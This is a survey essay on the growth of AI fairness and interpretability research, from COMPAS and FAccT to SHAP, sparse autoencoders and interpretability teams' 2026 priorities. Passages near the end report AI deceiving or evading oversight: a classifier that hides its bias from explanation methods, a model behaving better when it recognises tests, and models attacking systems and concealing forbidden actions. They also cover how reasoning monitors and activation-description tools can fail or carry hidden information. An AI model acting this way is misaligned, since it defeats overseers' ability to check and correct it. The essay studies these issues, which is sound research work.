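Some of these ideas come from educational and employment testing, where researchers argued over competing definitions of a fair test in the 1960s and 1970s. Computer scientists took up the subject in earnest around 2010, at first under names such as "discrimination-aware data mining". In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed that a model should treat similar individuals similarly. They also showed that a decision-maker could satisfy demographic parity and still treat a group badly, for example by deliberately picking its least suitable members. A workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning first met in 2014. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021*, the number of papers at AI conferences with ethics-related words in their titles had grown since 2015.

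The best-known dispute began in May 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts used to assess defendants. In data from Broward County, Florida, about 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend within two years had received a medium- or high-risk score, compared with about 23% of the white defendants. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race. ProPublica in effect tested for equalized odds and Northpointe for calibration. An imperfect tool could not have satisfied both, because about 51% of the Black defendants in the data were rearrested, compared with 39% of the white defendants.

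The dispute gave researchers a public case, a dataset and a mathematical problem. The impossibility results and *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* followed within months. In that paper, Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro defined equalized odds and showed how to adjust a trained model to satisfy it.

The field's own conference, the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, first met in New York in February 2018. Its organizers expected more than 450 researchers, policymakers and practitioners (FAccT, 2018). The conference, then called FAT*, affiliated with the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) in 2019 and adopted its present name, FAccT, just after the 2020 meeting.

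### Growth since 2020

The AI Index has the longest consistent count of papers on fairness and bias. Its 2026 chart labels the fairness bars only from 2021 on, but some of the missing values can be calculated from the other numbers. In 2020, the four subtopics total 524 papers, of which 426 are on privacy, explainability and security, leaving 98 on fairness. The same method confirms the years of the labelled bars, since for 2022 it gives 92 privacy papers, the same number as in the AI Index's 2024 edition.

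| Year | Fairness-and-bias papers, six venues | Ratio to all papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS (2021 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 98 (inferred) | 78 |
| 2021 | 150 | 100 |
| 2022 | 169 | 98 |
| 2023 | 212 | 93 |
| 2024 | 408 | 133 |
| 2025 | 462 | 109 |

The number of fairness papers more than tripled between 2021 and 2025, but its ratio to the size of the conferences ended only slightly above where it started. This ratio has the same mismatch of venues as the earlier tests. The number of fairness papers grew more slowly than the conferences in 2022 and 2023, then nearly doubled in 2024, as did the count for security and safety.

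Growth at specialist venues explains part of that jump. AIES, a conference on AI ethics in general, received between 235 and 278 submissions a year from 2021 to 2023, then 468 in 2024 and 748 in 2025 (AIES, 2025). It accepted 82 more papers in 2024 than in 2023. Even if all 82 had counted as fairness papers, they would explain less than half of that year's increase of 196 papers in the AI Index.

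FAccT has also grown every year since 2024:

| Year | Submissions | Accepted papers | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 725 | About 175 | 24.1% |
| 2025 | 812 | 218 | 26.8% |
| 2026 | 985 | 325 | 33% |

The 2026 FAccT meeting had more papers than the first four meetings combined, which had 224 including extended abstracts. But accepted papers overstate how fast the field is growing. Between 2024 and 2026 they rose by about 86%, while submissions rose by 36%. At the 2024 acceptance rate, the 2026 submissions would have produced about 237 papers. FAccT (2026) attributes the increase to the quality of the papers and to a new "revise and resubmit" stage, which gave 304 borderline papers another chance and led to 216 acceptances. FAccT (2025) had also credited quality for the higher acceptance rate in 2025. Submissions grew by 12% in 2025 and 21% in 2026, which is healthy but slow compared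 with the general conferences, where accepted papers more than doubled over the same two years.

The AI Index probably misses some of this work. It classified 147 of FAccT's 218 papers in 2025 (67.43%) as responsible AI, although the conference is devoted to that subject. Some of the other 71 may have been about something else, but technical keywords are likely to miss papers on labour, institutions or law.

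### The shrinking share of fairness theory

*How Does Research Evolve?* (Muntakim, Khan and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, found a decline in papers on fairness theory. It grouped 32,559 papers from machine learning, computer vision and language processing into topics based on their abstracts, then divided the number of papers in each topic from 2022–2024 by the number from 2019–2021. Fairness theory had the second-lowest ratio, 0.58, after a topic on classical inference methods at 0.51. The most typical paper in the fairness topic is about training a model to minimise its errors subject to a fairness constraint, the kind of work that followed the 2016 results.

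Muntakim and colleagues describe this as a fall in the absolute number of papers. That is true of their sample but probably not of NeurIPS, the source of all their machine-learning papers. They aimed to sample about 1,500 papers per field per year, and a cap like this hides a conference's growth. Suppose a conference publishes 1,500 papers, 60 of them on fairness theory, and a few years later publishes 4,000, 100 of them on fairness theory. A sample of 1,500 would contain all 60 in the first year and about 38 in the later one. The ratio of the later count to the earlier one would be 0.63, although the conference's output of fairness-theory papers had risen by two-thirds.

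The ratio of 0.58 is therefore closer to a change in share than in number. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS together published 1.92 times as many papers in 2022–2024 as in 2019–2021. If NeurIPS grew at that rate, the number of fairness-theory papers there changed by a factor of about 0.58 × 1.92 = 1.11. This correction is approximate, so the number is best described as roughly level. The ratio is not purely a change in share, because the yearly samples differed in size. They contain 9,344 NeurIPS papers over ten years, fewer than the 15,000 the cap allows.

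Over the same two periods, the total number of fairness papers at least doubled. The AI Index counts add up to 789 fairness papers for 2022–2024. For 2019 its figures leave 146 papers for fairness and explainability combined, so the total for 2019–2021 cannot exceed 146 + 98 + 150 = 394. Fairness research as a whole therefore grew at least as fast as the conferences, while work on formal criteria fell well behind. New papers on other aspects of fairness more than made up for the shortfall in theory papers.

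Research on bias in language models shows the same pattern within a narrower field. In *LLLMs*, Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to pick out 14,648 papers on the limitations of such models from about 250,000 published between 2022 and early 2025, then sorted them by type of limitation. On arXiv, the share on bias and fairness fell from a peak near 25% to about 13%, a statistically significant decline. At a group of conferences, mainly in language processing, the share fell from about 17% in mid-2023 to 10% in late 2024, but this decline was not statistically significant.

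These percentages are shares of a fast-growing total. Kostikova and colleagues report that research on limitations grew 28-fold on arXiv. Even if bias and fairness had started at its peak of 25%, a final share of 13% would mean that the topic grew more than fourteen-fold. Its share fell because work on security, alignment and image-and-text models grew faster. A second method assigned each paper to a single topic, and social bias was the largest on arXiv, at 16.8% of the papers. Although research on bias and fairness grew, a newcomer to language-model research was less likely to choose the topic in 2025 than in 2022.

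### From formal criteria to institutions and language models

FAccT's early programmes already covered more than the mathematics of fairness. For *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) read all 224 papers from 2018–2021, analysed their text and citations with automated methods, and surveyed people in the community. They classed 69% of the papers as about fairness, 26% as about transparency and 26% as about accountability, with some papers in more than one category. Most of the fairness papers dealt with unequal outcomes between groups, and few with whether a procedure was fair. Machine learning dominated throughout, although the conference's remit covers any computational system that affects society.

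Many of the experiments used the same few datasets. Of 75 papers that used an existing dataset, about 19% used Adult Income, which comes from the 1994 US census, and 17% used COMPAS. A method that equalises error rates on these datasets may not do so for hospital patients or job applicants, so a large number of such papers is weak evidence of progress in other settings.

Over those four years, papers on law, social science and ethics became more common, and accountability was covered more each year. FAccT's organisers encouraged the change. For 2020, they appointed separate selection committees for law and for the social sciences and humanities. In the call for the 2021 meeting, in FAccT's *Important Dates*, they invited critical work that questions the field's core assumptions. The shift therefore partly reflects which work the conference asked for and had reviewers to judge, as well as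 what researchers wanted to study.

In 2026, evaluation was the main focus of 115 of the 325 papers accepted at FAccT, the largest group. Another 78 dealt with people's experiences of and interactions with AI systems, 40 with power and practice, 32 (about one in ten) with building and deploying systems, and 30 each with law and policy and with normative foundations. These categories do not match those of Laufer and colleagues, so they cannot be used to measure a trend. They do show that the conference has not simply moved from mathematics to law, since far more papers focused on evaluation than on law and policy.

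Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *From Interpretability to Control*, classified all 144 papers in the proceedings of TrustNLP, an annual workshop on trustworthy language processing. The number of papers on fairness and bias was 2 in 2021, then 3, 6, 6, 7 and, in 2026, 6. Over the same years the workshop grew from 8 papers to 41, so the share on fairness and bias fell from 25% to 15%. These counts are so small that if one more of the 8 papers in 2021 had been on fairness, the first share would have been 38%. Still, the count has stayed roughly flat since 2023, while the workshop has grown by almost half.

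Research questions about fairness changed more than the number of papers did. Early papers measured bias in fixed representations of words or in training text, for example by comparing gender bias in Wikipedia across nine languages. After ChatGPT's release, researchers began to audit what models write, including how they treat people with disabilities or particular first names. From 2024, several papers examined trade-offs. One found that a less resource-intensive way of adapting a model kept most of its accuracy but could worsen existing bias for some groups. Another found that making a model fairer did not reliably make it easier to explain. Gupta and colleagues conclude that fairness is turning from a goal in itself into one constraint among several.

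This change makes fairness research harder to count. A paper that reports bias as one of six test results may do as much for fairness as a paper devoted to it, but a classifier that sorts papers by main subject will exclude the first paper. The formal criteria also fit the new systems poorly. Equalized odds requires a correct answer and a yes-or-no decision for each person, and there is neither when a chatbot writes a reference letter.

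### Money, companies and law

Public funding came after the field had grown enough to have its own conference. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Amazon announced a joint programme on fairness in AI, worth up to $20 million over three years. Conference papers on fairness rose from 98 in 2020 to 150 in 2021, which fits the timing of the first grants, but no one has shown how many of those papers depended on the programme.

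Companies helped drive the research but did not support it reliably. According to the *2022 AI Index Report* (Ngo, 2022), researchers with industry affiliations published 71% more papers at ethics conferences than the year before. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. Google dismissed her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, two months later. Twitter cut its machine-learning ethics team in November 2022, and Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in early 2023 but kept other staff who worked on responsible AI.

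The AI Index count of papers rose from 212 in 2023 to 408 in 2024 despite the cuts, which suggests that the field did not depend on such teams. The cuts may still have done damage that the count does not capture, since researchers inside a company can study systems and data that outsiders never see.

Regulation has given researchers new things to study. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to have automated hiring tools independently audited for bias and to publish a summary of the results. FAccT's *List of accepted papers* includes an analysis of those audits. The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and requires providers of high-risk systems to check their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination. In a survey of businesses for the AI Index, 43% said the Act influenced their responsible-AI decisions in 2025, up from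 41% a year earlier.

US federal policy has moved in the opposite direction since January 2025, when President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. In April he ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules on disparate impact. Under this legal doctrine, a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful because it harms one group more than another. Demographic parity is the formal criterion closest to it. The NSF also began cancelling grants in April that it considered to be about diversity, equity and inclusion. In July Trump ordered agencies to avoid buying language models that promote such ideas, and in a December order he criticised Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination.

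The grant cancellations came too late to explain the drop in responsible-AI papers from the United States in 2025. Stanford HAI counts 394 that year, down from 788 in 2024, while China's number rose from 322 to 812. ICLR, AAAI, ICML and FAccT had all closed submissions for their 2025 meetings by the end of January, within days of the change of government, so most of the work behind those papers was finished before any grant was cancelled. The figures also cover more than fairness. The United States count halved so abruptly that a change in how the AI Index assigned papers to countries may be part of the explanation.

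FAccT's 2026 meeting is a better test, because authors submitted their papers in January 2026, a year into the new policy. Submissions reached a record, which rules out a worldwide collapse of the field. But FAccT did not break the total down by country, so the American share may have fallen. Research funded by grants from 2023 or 2024 could also still be reaching conferences. If lost funding reduces output, the drop is more likely to appear in 2027 or later.

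Companies' priorities have shifted more visibly. In the AI Index survey, the share of businesses actively working to reduce equity and fairness risks fell from 29% in 2024 to 22% in 2025, the largest fall for any risk listed. The share working on inaccuracy rose by 16 percentage points, and the share working on cybersecurity rose by 8. The survey does not show why, but one possible reason is political pressure, and another is that firms adopting language models ran into false answers and security problems first.

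### The abstraction critique

The most influential criticism of formal fairness came from within the field. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Andrew Selbst and colleagues argued that computer scientists define a problem by its inputs and outputs and leave out the people and institutions around it. A definition of fairness that applies only to the model may have little to do with whether people receive fair treatment. The paper was the most cited in Laufer and colleagues' cluster of work on social science, ethics and accountability.

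Selbst and colleagues described five ways to go wrong, which they called traps:

- Researchers model only part of the system. A risk score may satisfy equalized odds, but the judge who reads it may follow it for some defendants and overrule it for others.
- They move a tool from one setting to another, although a fair way to select job applicants may be a poor way to set bail.
- They treat a mathematical definition as the whole meaning of fairness, which also depends on procedure and context and which people can reasonably dispute.
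- They ignore how a new tool changes the organisation that adopts it, for instance by making officials care more about whatever the tool measures.
- They assume that the answer is a better tool, when it may be to use none.

COMPAS illustrates several of these. The data record whether the police arrested someone again, not whether that person committed a crime. If the police watch one neighbourhood more closely, its residents will have a higher base rate of rearrest in the data. A tool could perfectly meet any of the three criteria when measured on rearrest and still pass on the effects of unequal policing. The criteria also rest on the assumption that the court should detain people on the basis of a prediction.

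Defenders of formal work accept much of this but argue that the mathematics is still useful. In *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2020), Rediet Abebe and colleagues argued that computational research can help even when it cannot solve a social problem. It can measure a harm, force an institution to state exactly what it is trying to achieve, or prove that a promised technical solution cannot work. The impossibility results, for example, showed that ProPublica and Northpointe were using different standards and that no tool could meet both in Broward County. Someone therefore had to make a political choice between them.

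The reply succeeds for formal work that clarifies a choice or exposes a limit, but it is much weaker for the many papers that propose another training method and report a better fairness score on Adult Income or COMPAS, because these papers usually adopt the dataset's framing of the problem. People in the field seem to draw a similar distinction. Respondents to the survey by Laufer and colleagues rated algorithm development fairly high for intellectual merit but lower for its benefit to society. Some complained of narrow technical definitions that companies could use to excuse existing practices. Only 60 of the 918 people contacted replied, so the results may mostly reflect those with strong views.

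### Use in practice

Formal criteria have reached some systems in use, usually because a law or a lawsuit required it. The bias audits under Local Law 144 report an impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects members of one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. A ratio of 1 for every group is demographic parity. US regulators have used a similar comparison since 1978, when federal guidelines treated a ratio below four-fifths as a sign of possible discrimination. The measure therefore comes more from employment law than from machine-learning research.

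For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers for the documents required by the New York law. They found audit reports from 18. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because each employer decides whether its tools are covered, and outsiders usually cannot check that decision. The finding fits the argument of Selbst and colleagues. The statistic is easy to define, but its effect depends on who has to calculate it and who can challenge the result.

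Advertising offers a stronger case because a very large product uses a formal measure, backed by a court settlement and an outside reviewer. In 2022, Meta agreed to change how it delivers housing adverts to settle a discrimination lawsuit by the US Department of Justice. Its new system compares the sex and estimated race of the people who see an advert with those of everyone eligible to see it, and adjusts delivery to narrow the gap.

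Neither example shows how often companies use fairness methods voluntarily. The 22% of businesses that say they actively reduce fairness risks may mean anything from a written policy to a constraint in training. Developers of the leading language models rarely publish fairness test results. Laufer and colleagues asked for opinions about impact and did not trace deployments. Respondents gave the highest ratings to work on criminal justice and hiring, which already had the attention of courts, journalists and regulators.

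## Explainability and interpretability

A bank that rejects a loan application under a written policy can point to the rule it applied. If a neural network made the decision, the bank has only numerical weights, which nobody can read as reasons. Explainability researchers try to supply the reasons, mostly with post-hoc methods, which explain an output after the model has produced it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the computation inside the network that led to the output. Both groups call their subject "interpretability", and several publication counts combine the two fields.

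### How a post-hoc explanation works

Most popular explanation methods are feature attributions, which give each input feature a number for its contribution to one output. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, bases these numbers on the Shapley value, a game-theory rule for dividing a payoff among players. Here the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output.

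Suppose a model uses income and existing debt to estimate an applicant's chance of repaying a loan. Its average estimate is 40%, and its estimate for one applicant is 90%. To divide the extra 50 percentage points between the two features, an analyst needs to know what the model would estimate from only one of them. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so the analyst keeps one feature at the applicant's value, fills in the other with values from other people in the data, and averages the model's estimates.

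| Features kept at the applicant's values | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Income only | 60% |
| Debt only | 50% |
| Income and debt | 90% |

Adding income first raises the estimate by 20 points, and adding it after debt raises it by 40. The Shapley value is the average over both orders, so income gets 30 points. Adding debt first raises the estimate by 10 points, and adding it second raises it by 30, so debt gets 20. The two values add up to 50 points, the total increase from adding both.

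For n features, write v(S) for the average estimate when the analyst keeps the features in the set S at the applicant's values. The Shapley value of feature i is:

φ_i = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the fraction of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. With 30 features there are more than a billion sets, so the software samples some of them or uses shortcuts that work for particular kinds of model.

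In the small example, income alone adds 20 points and debt alone adds 10, so the other 20 of the 50 points come from the combination. The Shapley value splits those 20 equally, so an applicant who sees only "30 and 20" cannot tell that the features interacted. Filling in values from other people can also create impossible cases, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of employment, and the model's output for these cases still affects the explanation.

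Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published LIME in 2016. It makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation, and they can change if the analyst defines "close" differently. LIME and the general version of SHAP need only a model's inputs and outputs, so they work even when a company keeps the model's internals secret.

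### Reverse-engineering the network

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, likened mechanistic interpretability to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, divides reverse engineering into three steps: split the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test the description. In the loan example, a researcher might suspect that certain neurons compute the ratio of debt to income. To test this, the researcher could set those neurons to the values they take for another applicant and check whether the estimate changes as it should if the description is right.

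The first step has caused the most trouble because many single neurons, the obvious parts to study, seemed to respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores several unrelated concepts in the same neurons.

Researchers tried to undo this with sparse autoencoders. Write x for a network's activations, the list of numbers that one of its layers computes for an input. The autoencoder turns x into a much longer list z and then tries to rebuild x from it:

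z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂z + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations and the second penalises large entries in z. Most entries of z therefore end up at zero, and researchers hope that each of the few active ones represents a single concept. The method dominated the field for a time. *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, a review of AI safety work in 2025, lists 44 papers on sparse coding, 12 on tracing behaviour to training data and 3 on matching a network to a known algorithm.

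The boundary between mechanistic interpretability and explainability is blurred because some post-hoc explanation methods use a network's internal gradients, and mechanistic researchers also study trained models. The fields differ more clearly in their standards of success. A post-hoc explanation should help people who use the model or are affected by its decisions, while a mechanistic explanation should predict what happens when a researcher changes part of the network.

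### The wave after 2016

Explanation was a research topic by the 1970s, when medical expert systems such as MYCIN could display the rules behind their advice. The modern wave dates from 2016, when LIME appeared and the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced a programme on explainable AI, which ran from 2017 to 2021. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, also adopted in 2016, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. DARPA's teams tested their systems on users, and in a 2021 retrospective David Gunning and colleagues reported that users preferred systems with explanations, but that explanations improved performance only on tasks hard enough for people to need them.

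By the end of 2019, some researchers counted explainability as a large part of AI safety. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for work from 1985 to 2019, adjusting their search terms until about 90% of the sampled results were relevant. They called interpretability, including explainable AI, the most important source of growth in the field. They also doubted its long-term value, because explanations are not guaranteed to be truthful if a system or developer sets out to mislead, and because people may not understand even a faithful explanation of a very advanced idea.

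Much of the literature that Juric and colleagues counted had little to do with advanced AI. *Expert Systems with Applications* published the most papers on technical safety (249), and common keywords included decision trees (1,017 papers) and fuzzy systems (929). Their finding is therefore good evidence that interpretability research was growing in applied computing, but weaker evidence about research on dangerous systems.

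The AI Index reports a yearly count for transparency and explainability. The values below fit the chart's totals, based on the same check used for fairness. The last column has the same venue mismatch as the earlier tests.

| Year | Transparency-and-explainability papers, six venues | Ratio to all papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS (2020 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 134 | 100 |
| 2021 | 189 | 118 |
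| 2022 | 231 | 126 |
| 2023 | 393 | 161 |
| 2024 | 355 | 109 |
| 2025 | 405 | 89 |

The number of papers nearly tripled between 2020 and 2023, fell by 10% in 2024, and in 2025 was only 3% above its 2023 level. The ratio peaked in 2023 and fell by 45% over the next two years. Of the AI Index's four subtopics, this one comes closest to the expected shape of a wave, with a fast rise, a plateau in the count and a steep loss of share. Stanford HAI does not explain the 2024 drop of 38 papers. A change in vocabulary could account for it, because a mechanistic interpretability paper may describe "circuits", "features" or "steering" without using a term on the keyword list.

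Conferences are also a poor guide to where people use explanations. In *Recent Applications of Explainable AI (XAI)* (2024), Mirka Saarela and Vili Podgorelec analysed 512 journal articles, published over about three years, that applied explainable AI to practical problems. Health was the most common field, especially cancer diagnosis, COVID-19 and medical imaging, followed by areas such as agriculture, industry, security and finance. SHAP and LIME were the main methods. Three years are too few to show a trend, but these methods from 2016 and 2017 were evidently still spreading through applied journals while the conference count levelled off. A researcher who looked only at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS could mistake a topic's move into other fields for its decline.

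In the AI Index survey, the share of businesses that considered explainability a relevant risk fell from 40% in 2024 to 36% in 2025, and the share actively working on it fell from 26% to 23%.

### One wave or two?

Interpretability has grown quickly within AI safety. In the 2026 conference classification, adversarial robustness was the largest safety topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Over the whole period, interpretability is the largest of 17 topics, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers (28%), followed by alignment training with 457 and adversarial robustness with 298. The ranking depends partly on how finely the classification divides its topics. Adversarial robustness, red teaming and safeguards would rank first if combined, with 783 papers.

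The classification contains only 215 safety papers of any kind from before 2024, so at least 442 of its 657 interpretability papers appeared between 2024 and 2026. The AI Index count for explainability hardly grew between 2023 and 2025, so the two series probably cover largely different papers. This fits the classification's separation of explainable AI from safety.

A smaller dataset supports the idea of a single topic that declined and recovered. Gupta and colleagues counted the explainability papers at the TrustNLP workshop and found 5 in 2021, 4 in 2022, 2 in 2023, 3 in 2024, 2 in 2025 and 13 in 2026. Their share of the workshop's papers fell from 63% in 2021 to 7% in 2023, then recovered to 32% in 2026. The text gives the 2026 count as 11 in one place, which would not change the pattern. Gupta and colleagues attribute the early fall to a change in how people used models. In 2021 and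 2022, researchers had direct access to a model and could show which features drove its decision. Once they had to use chatbots through a company's interface, they turned to checking whether the answers were true. The recovery came from work on sparse autoencoders, probes and steering, which Gupta and colleagues see as new ways to answer the old question of why a model did something.

Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe argued in *Mechanistic?* (2024) that the word "mechanistic" has both a technical meaning, concerning causal explanations of a model's internals, and a cultural one, referring to a community that grew up around AI alignment. Language-processing researchers had studied models' internals for years before that community formed. If "mechanistic" partly describes who wrote a paper, some of the apparent succession from one research wave to the next is a new group publishing under a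 new name while an older group continued its work.

Describing this work as one renewed wave or as two waves is partly right in both cases, but two waves fits a publication curve better. The counts move separately, the applied journals still use the older methods, and the intended readers differ, since a patient or loan officer has no use for a list of neurons. For judging progress, the question the two literatures share matters more, because a validation failure in one may recur in the other. Tracking authors would help settle whether there is one wave or two, since the case for one renewed wave would be much stronger if most people now writing mechanistic papers had earlier published on attribution.

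### Tests of whether explanations explain

A wrong explanation can go unnoticed, unlike a broken defence against adversarial examples, because nobody has the true explanation to compare it with. Researchers have therefore looked for indirect tests.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests for saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. In one test, they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. In the other, they trained the network on shuffled labels, so that it could learn nothing real about the images. A map that hardly changes cannot be showing what the network learned. Maps from plain gradients and a method called Grad-CAM did change. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produce sharper and more convincing maps, but these barely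 changed when the upper layers became random. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced similar-looking images.

Alexander Binder and colleagues (2023) later found weaknesses in the first test. Neurons with large activations tend to keep a strong influence on the output even after the layers above them are randomized, so a correct explanation should change only partly. Uninformative maps made of noise can also score very well. The test can therefore expose some bad methods, but it cannot show that a method is good and is a poor way to rank methods.

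*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), by Blair Bilodeau and colleagues, proved a broader negative result. It covers methods that are both complete and linear, including the popular SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, and linear if its attributions for the sum of two models are the sums of its attributions for each. For reasonably flexible models, someone who uses such a method to infer how the model would respond to a change in a feature may do no better than random guessing.

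The single-feature models f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x² show how this can happen. Both equal 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1, so a complete method must assign the feature an attribution of 1 in each case. But at x = 1, a small increase in x raises f and lowers g. If the feature were an applicant's income, the applicant could not tell from the attribution whether earning slightly more would help. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then testing it on the model, here by changing the income and running the model again.

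Someone can also design a classifier to mislead explanation methods. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that a biased classifier can detect the artificial inputs these methods create. Their classifier used race to make decisions on real COMPAS records but switched to an irrelevant feature when it detected an artificial input, so the explanations often pointed to the irrelevant feature. The attack showed that the doubt Juric and colleagues raised about adversarial schemes was justified, at least for methods that depend on altered inputs.

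Few papers on explainability test their explanations on people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Ashley Suh and colleagues, 2025) found 18,254 papers with keywords on explainability or interpretability. Only 253 used terms that suggested human evaluation, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, carried out a study with people. The true rate is probably higher, because the search would miss studies that described their participants in other words, and because the total includes papers that never claimed to help users. But even if the search missed nine studies out of ten, about 93% of the papers would still have no study with people. Saarela and Podgorelec found that most studies in applied work relied on anecdotes or expert opinion to judge their explanations.

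The studies that exist have mixed results. In the original LIME paper, 27 students with some training in machine learning examined a deliberately bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Ten trusted it before they saw the explanations, and three did afterwards. The explanations helped, although the researchers had planted a single flaw that was easy to see. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people an AI adviser about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept its advice whether it was right or wrong, so they did not protect people from its errors. The team did no better with explanations than when the AI showed only its confidence.

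Mechanistic research has similar problems. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it made thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues point out that attribution, probing, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can all produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty and a test against specific alternatives. They also ask whether the data can single out one explanation, since several mechanisms may fit equally well.

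The 2026 TrustNLP papers include examples of both problems and better practice. One found that probes, small classifiers trained on a model's activations, distinguished types of reasoning very accurately only because the tasks had different formats. Another found that editing a single layer easily destroyed a model's recall of a fact but rarely repaired it. A researcher who saw only the damage might have concluded that the layer stored the fact.

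### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had long tried to explain completely how a network works by splitting it into understandable parts and describing how they interact. On 3 December 2026, the team announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that it now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The new work includes monitoring models for unstated bad intentions and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. The team also continues some basic research on how models think and generalise.

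Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described its shift from ambitious reverse engineering to concrete safety problems with measurable results.

These changes can be read as a retreat. Lindsey acknowledges that a complete account has proved difficult. DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, expecting that classifiers built on their features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this mostly turned out to be false. Nanda and colleagues concluded that reconstruction error was the wrong measure to track, because lowering it did not necessarily mean they understood the model any better. Critics had predicted disappointment. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that large networks are too complex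 to explain from their smallest parts upwards.

The argument for reading the change as a success is that some tools already help. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, partly because the model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers found a direction in its activations that corresponded to this awareness, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They did this without a complete account of how the model works.

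Lindsey also explains why the need has become more urgent. Safety teams rely heavily on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing any. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, so investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time.

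*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a promising Anthropic tool that translates activations into ordinary language. The team trained two copies of a language model together. The first writes a description of the activations, and the second tries to rebuild them from the description alone. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The team checked these cases with independent methods.

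Those checks are necessary because training rewards only accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. The two copies could in principle pass information through wording that misleads a person. Like the older post-hoc methods, the tool produces a plausible explanation that someone has to validate. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now bases some production monitors on such tools, but that they are not reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

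A third view is that the large laboratories have changed course too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who co-discovered the best-known example and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, retrained the image model behind much of that evidence with ordinary improvements to its architecture. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were interpretable, compared with 99–100% in the new model, which had the same size and training data. In early audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of the neuron responses examined had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started estimated that about 1.7% of a language model's neurons were interpretable.

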